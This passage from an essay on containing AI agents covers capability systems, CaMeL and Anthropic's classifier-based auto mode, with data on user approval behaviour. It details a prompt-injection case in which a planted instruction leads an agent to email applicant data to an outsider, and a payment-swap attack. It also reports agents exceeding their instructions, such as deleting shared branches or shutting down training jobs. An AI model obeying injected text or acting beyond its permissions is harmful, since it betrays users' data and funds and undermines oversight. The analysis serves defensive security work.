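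*CAPMAS* (2026) is closer to the older capability systems. When one agent delegates work to another, it passes on a token that can carry fewer rights than its own but never more. Dennis and Van Horn's debugger limited an inferior computation in a similar way. But the tokens don't specify which rights a request such as "sort out my travel" requires, so CAPMAS also needs a component that infers them from the user's words. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated request can lead such a component to grant too many rights.

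*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) traces its approach back to Dennis and Van Horn, EROS and CapDesk. It argues that the classical systems trusted a program to look after its own capabilities, and that nobody should trust an AI agent to do the same. This exaggerates the difference, since KeyKOS's factory existed so that an oil company could run a program it distrusted. AI agents do pose a new and harder problem, because the oil company knew which data the program needed, while an agent's user often leaves the agent to find that out.

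Even good limits on each agent can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack, a messaging service. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider:

1. The database agent returned the records, including the planted instruction. Its planning model never saw them.
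2. The coordinating agent had them summarized. Its planning model didn't see them either.
3. The coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, much as the Plessey and Cambridge machines kept capabilities and data in separate segments. The fix stopped every attack in their tests but lowered task success by another 3.2 points. It also adds a compatibility problem, because an agent from another company can't take part safely if it accepts only plain messages.

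### What users choose

The best evidence about users' behavior comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Users who found this tiresome could run it in a sandbox or switch the checks off. These figures are from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

| What Claude Code users did | Share |
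|---|---|
| **Approved a request for permission** | 97% of requests |
| **Wrote a rule to allow some shell commands without asking** | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| **Started with permission checks bypassed** | 25% of interactive sessions |
| **Rejected a plan that the agent proposed** | 39% of plans |

Experience doesn't seem to make people stricter with agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

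Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox, the strict option, "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new thing the agent needs, and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. In August 2026 Anthropic began making a different method the default, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In October it announced that it would extend this method to most Claude apps.

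To justify the change, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. An earlier version of the classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17 percent.

Anthropic was defending its own product, and testers working in an artificial environment had nothing of their own to lose. The quarter of sessions in which people turned the checks off is stronger evidence, because those people were doing their own work. The data show that people dislike frequent questions and setup. Nobody has offered them a strict design that needs little of either on this scale, so the data don't show whether they would reject one.

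### Pressure on developers in 2026

Companies that build agents also face pressure from competitors and governments. In February Anthropic revised its policy on safeguards for more powerful models. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The same reasoning would lead a company to reject a containment design that made its agents noticeably worse than a rival's.

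Other developments could help containment. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord has no legal force, but Illinois has an audit law, which gives auditing a firmer basis there.

Also in September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Containment would make such an argument easier, since engineers can check what an agent can reach more reliably than they can predict what it will try. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had paused training after its agents went beyond their limits.

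Auditors check for what their criteria require, so audits don't automatically favor strict designs. IBM, for example, removed capabilities from user programs on the AS/400 to earn a government security rating. If auditors ask mainly for approval prompts and activity logs, companies will build those.

### Reasons to expect adoption

Unix's conventions were hard to change because thousands of independent programmers relied on them. Far fewer companies build the leading AI agents, and they control the software around their models. Anthropic announced its new default on August 7 and began switching users to it a week later. Such a company could introduce a containment design the same way, as Google did when it put Fuchsia on its own displays. It could also keep most existing tools, since CaMeL needs only a fuller description of what each tool returns.

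These companies also use agents for their own work, so they suffer some of the damage themselves. Anthropic says its classifier stopped one of its agents from shutting down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In this respect AI developers resemble the telephone companies that bought Plessey's System 250, and Anderson's argument about misplaced incentives applies less to them.

Failures of AI agents are also easier to see. Few customers in 1982 had heard of an attack that the 432 would have stopped, whereas the deception of Atlas became public almost immediately. A few expensive incidents could persuade buyers or regulators to demand firm limits.

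Security specialists have received CaMeL well. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that it "seems like an important advance". Willison worries about asking ordinary people to write policies, but hopes that good default settings and a clear interface will make the approach practical. The main technical objection, that CaMeL reduces task success, will also weaken if that loss keeps shrinking as models improve.

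### Reasons to doubt it

People want agents that can read their data, look things up and act without supervision. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* argues that this combination makes agents both useful and dangerous, and says that trial projects fail when companies restrict agents too tightly. Sophos sells security products, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of restrictions.

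Early products are already setting conventions. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. Most of today's agents look at each result before choosing the next step, and developers design tools and working habits around that. An agent that has to plan first would disrupt those tools and habits, much as a system without Unix's "open" call disrupts old programs. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that task success fell sharply under every defense it tested with GPT-4o when tasks required more adjustment along the way.

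Weaker protection may also seem good enough. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models with the classifier on, and only 0.09 percent succeeded with no extra safeguards. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though they warn that stronger attacks have beaten every leading model. A buyer who sees no successful attacks with or without CaMeL has little reason to accept a loss of 13 points. Ordinary sandboxes similarly reduced the demand for CHERI.

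A company that controls its software can still decide against strict containment. Anthropic could have made its sandbox the default but chose the classifier instead. Competition gives other developers the same incentive to choose the design that interrupts their users least.

### Harm through permitted actions

A capability system can withhold a user's mail from a card game without making the game any worse, but an email agent needs that mail to do its job. Hardy's solution to the compiler problem worked because the customer chose the output file and gave the compiler access to that file alone, whereas people use agents largely to avoid making such choices.

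Garby and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. An attacker replaces the contents with a different payment request, so the agent reads the right file and uses the right tool but pays the attacker. Rules about where data may flow can prevent this only by forbidding every payment based on the file, including the one the user wanted. Garby and colleagues' own design failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times in this way. CaMeL's designers treat such attacks as outside their system's scope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies 14 cases in which the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task, so a rule about types of action could not distinguish them.

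An agent can also misuse its permissions without any attacker. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of code). The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on his own machine. A rule against deleting anything on the server would have prevented this, but would also have blocked a user who did want the shared copies removed.

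Narrower permissions can limit the damage a deceived agent does. If a user authorizes one payment of up to $100, the agent can lose at most $100. A person or another program still has to judge whether the payment is the one the user wanted.
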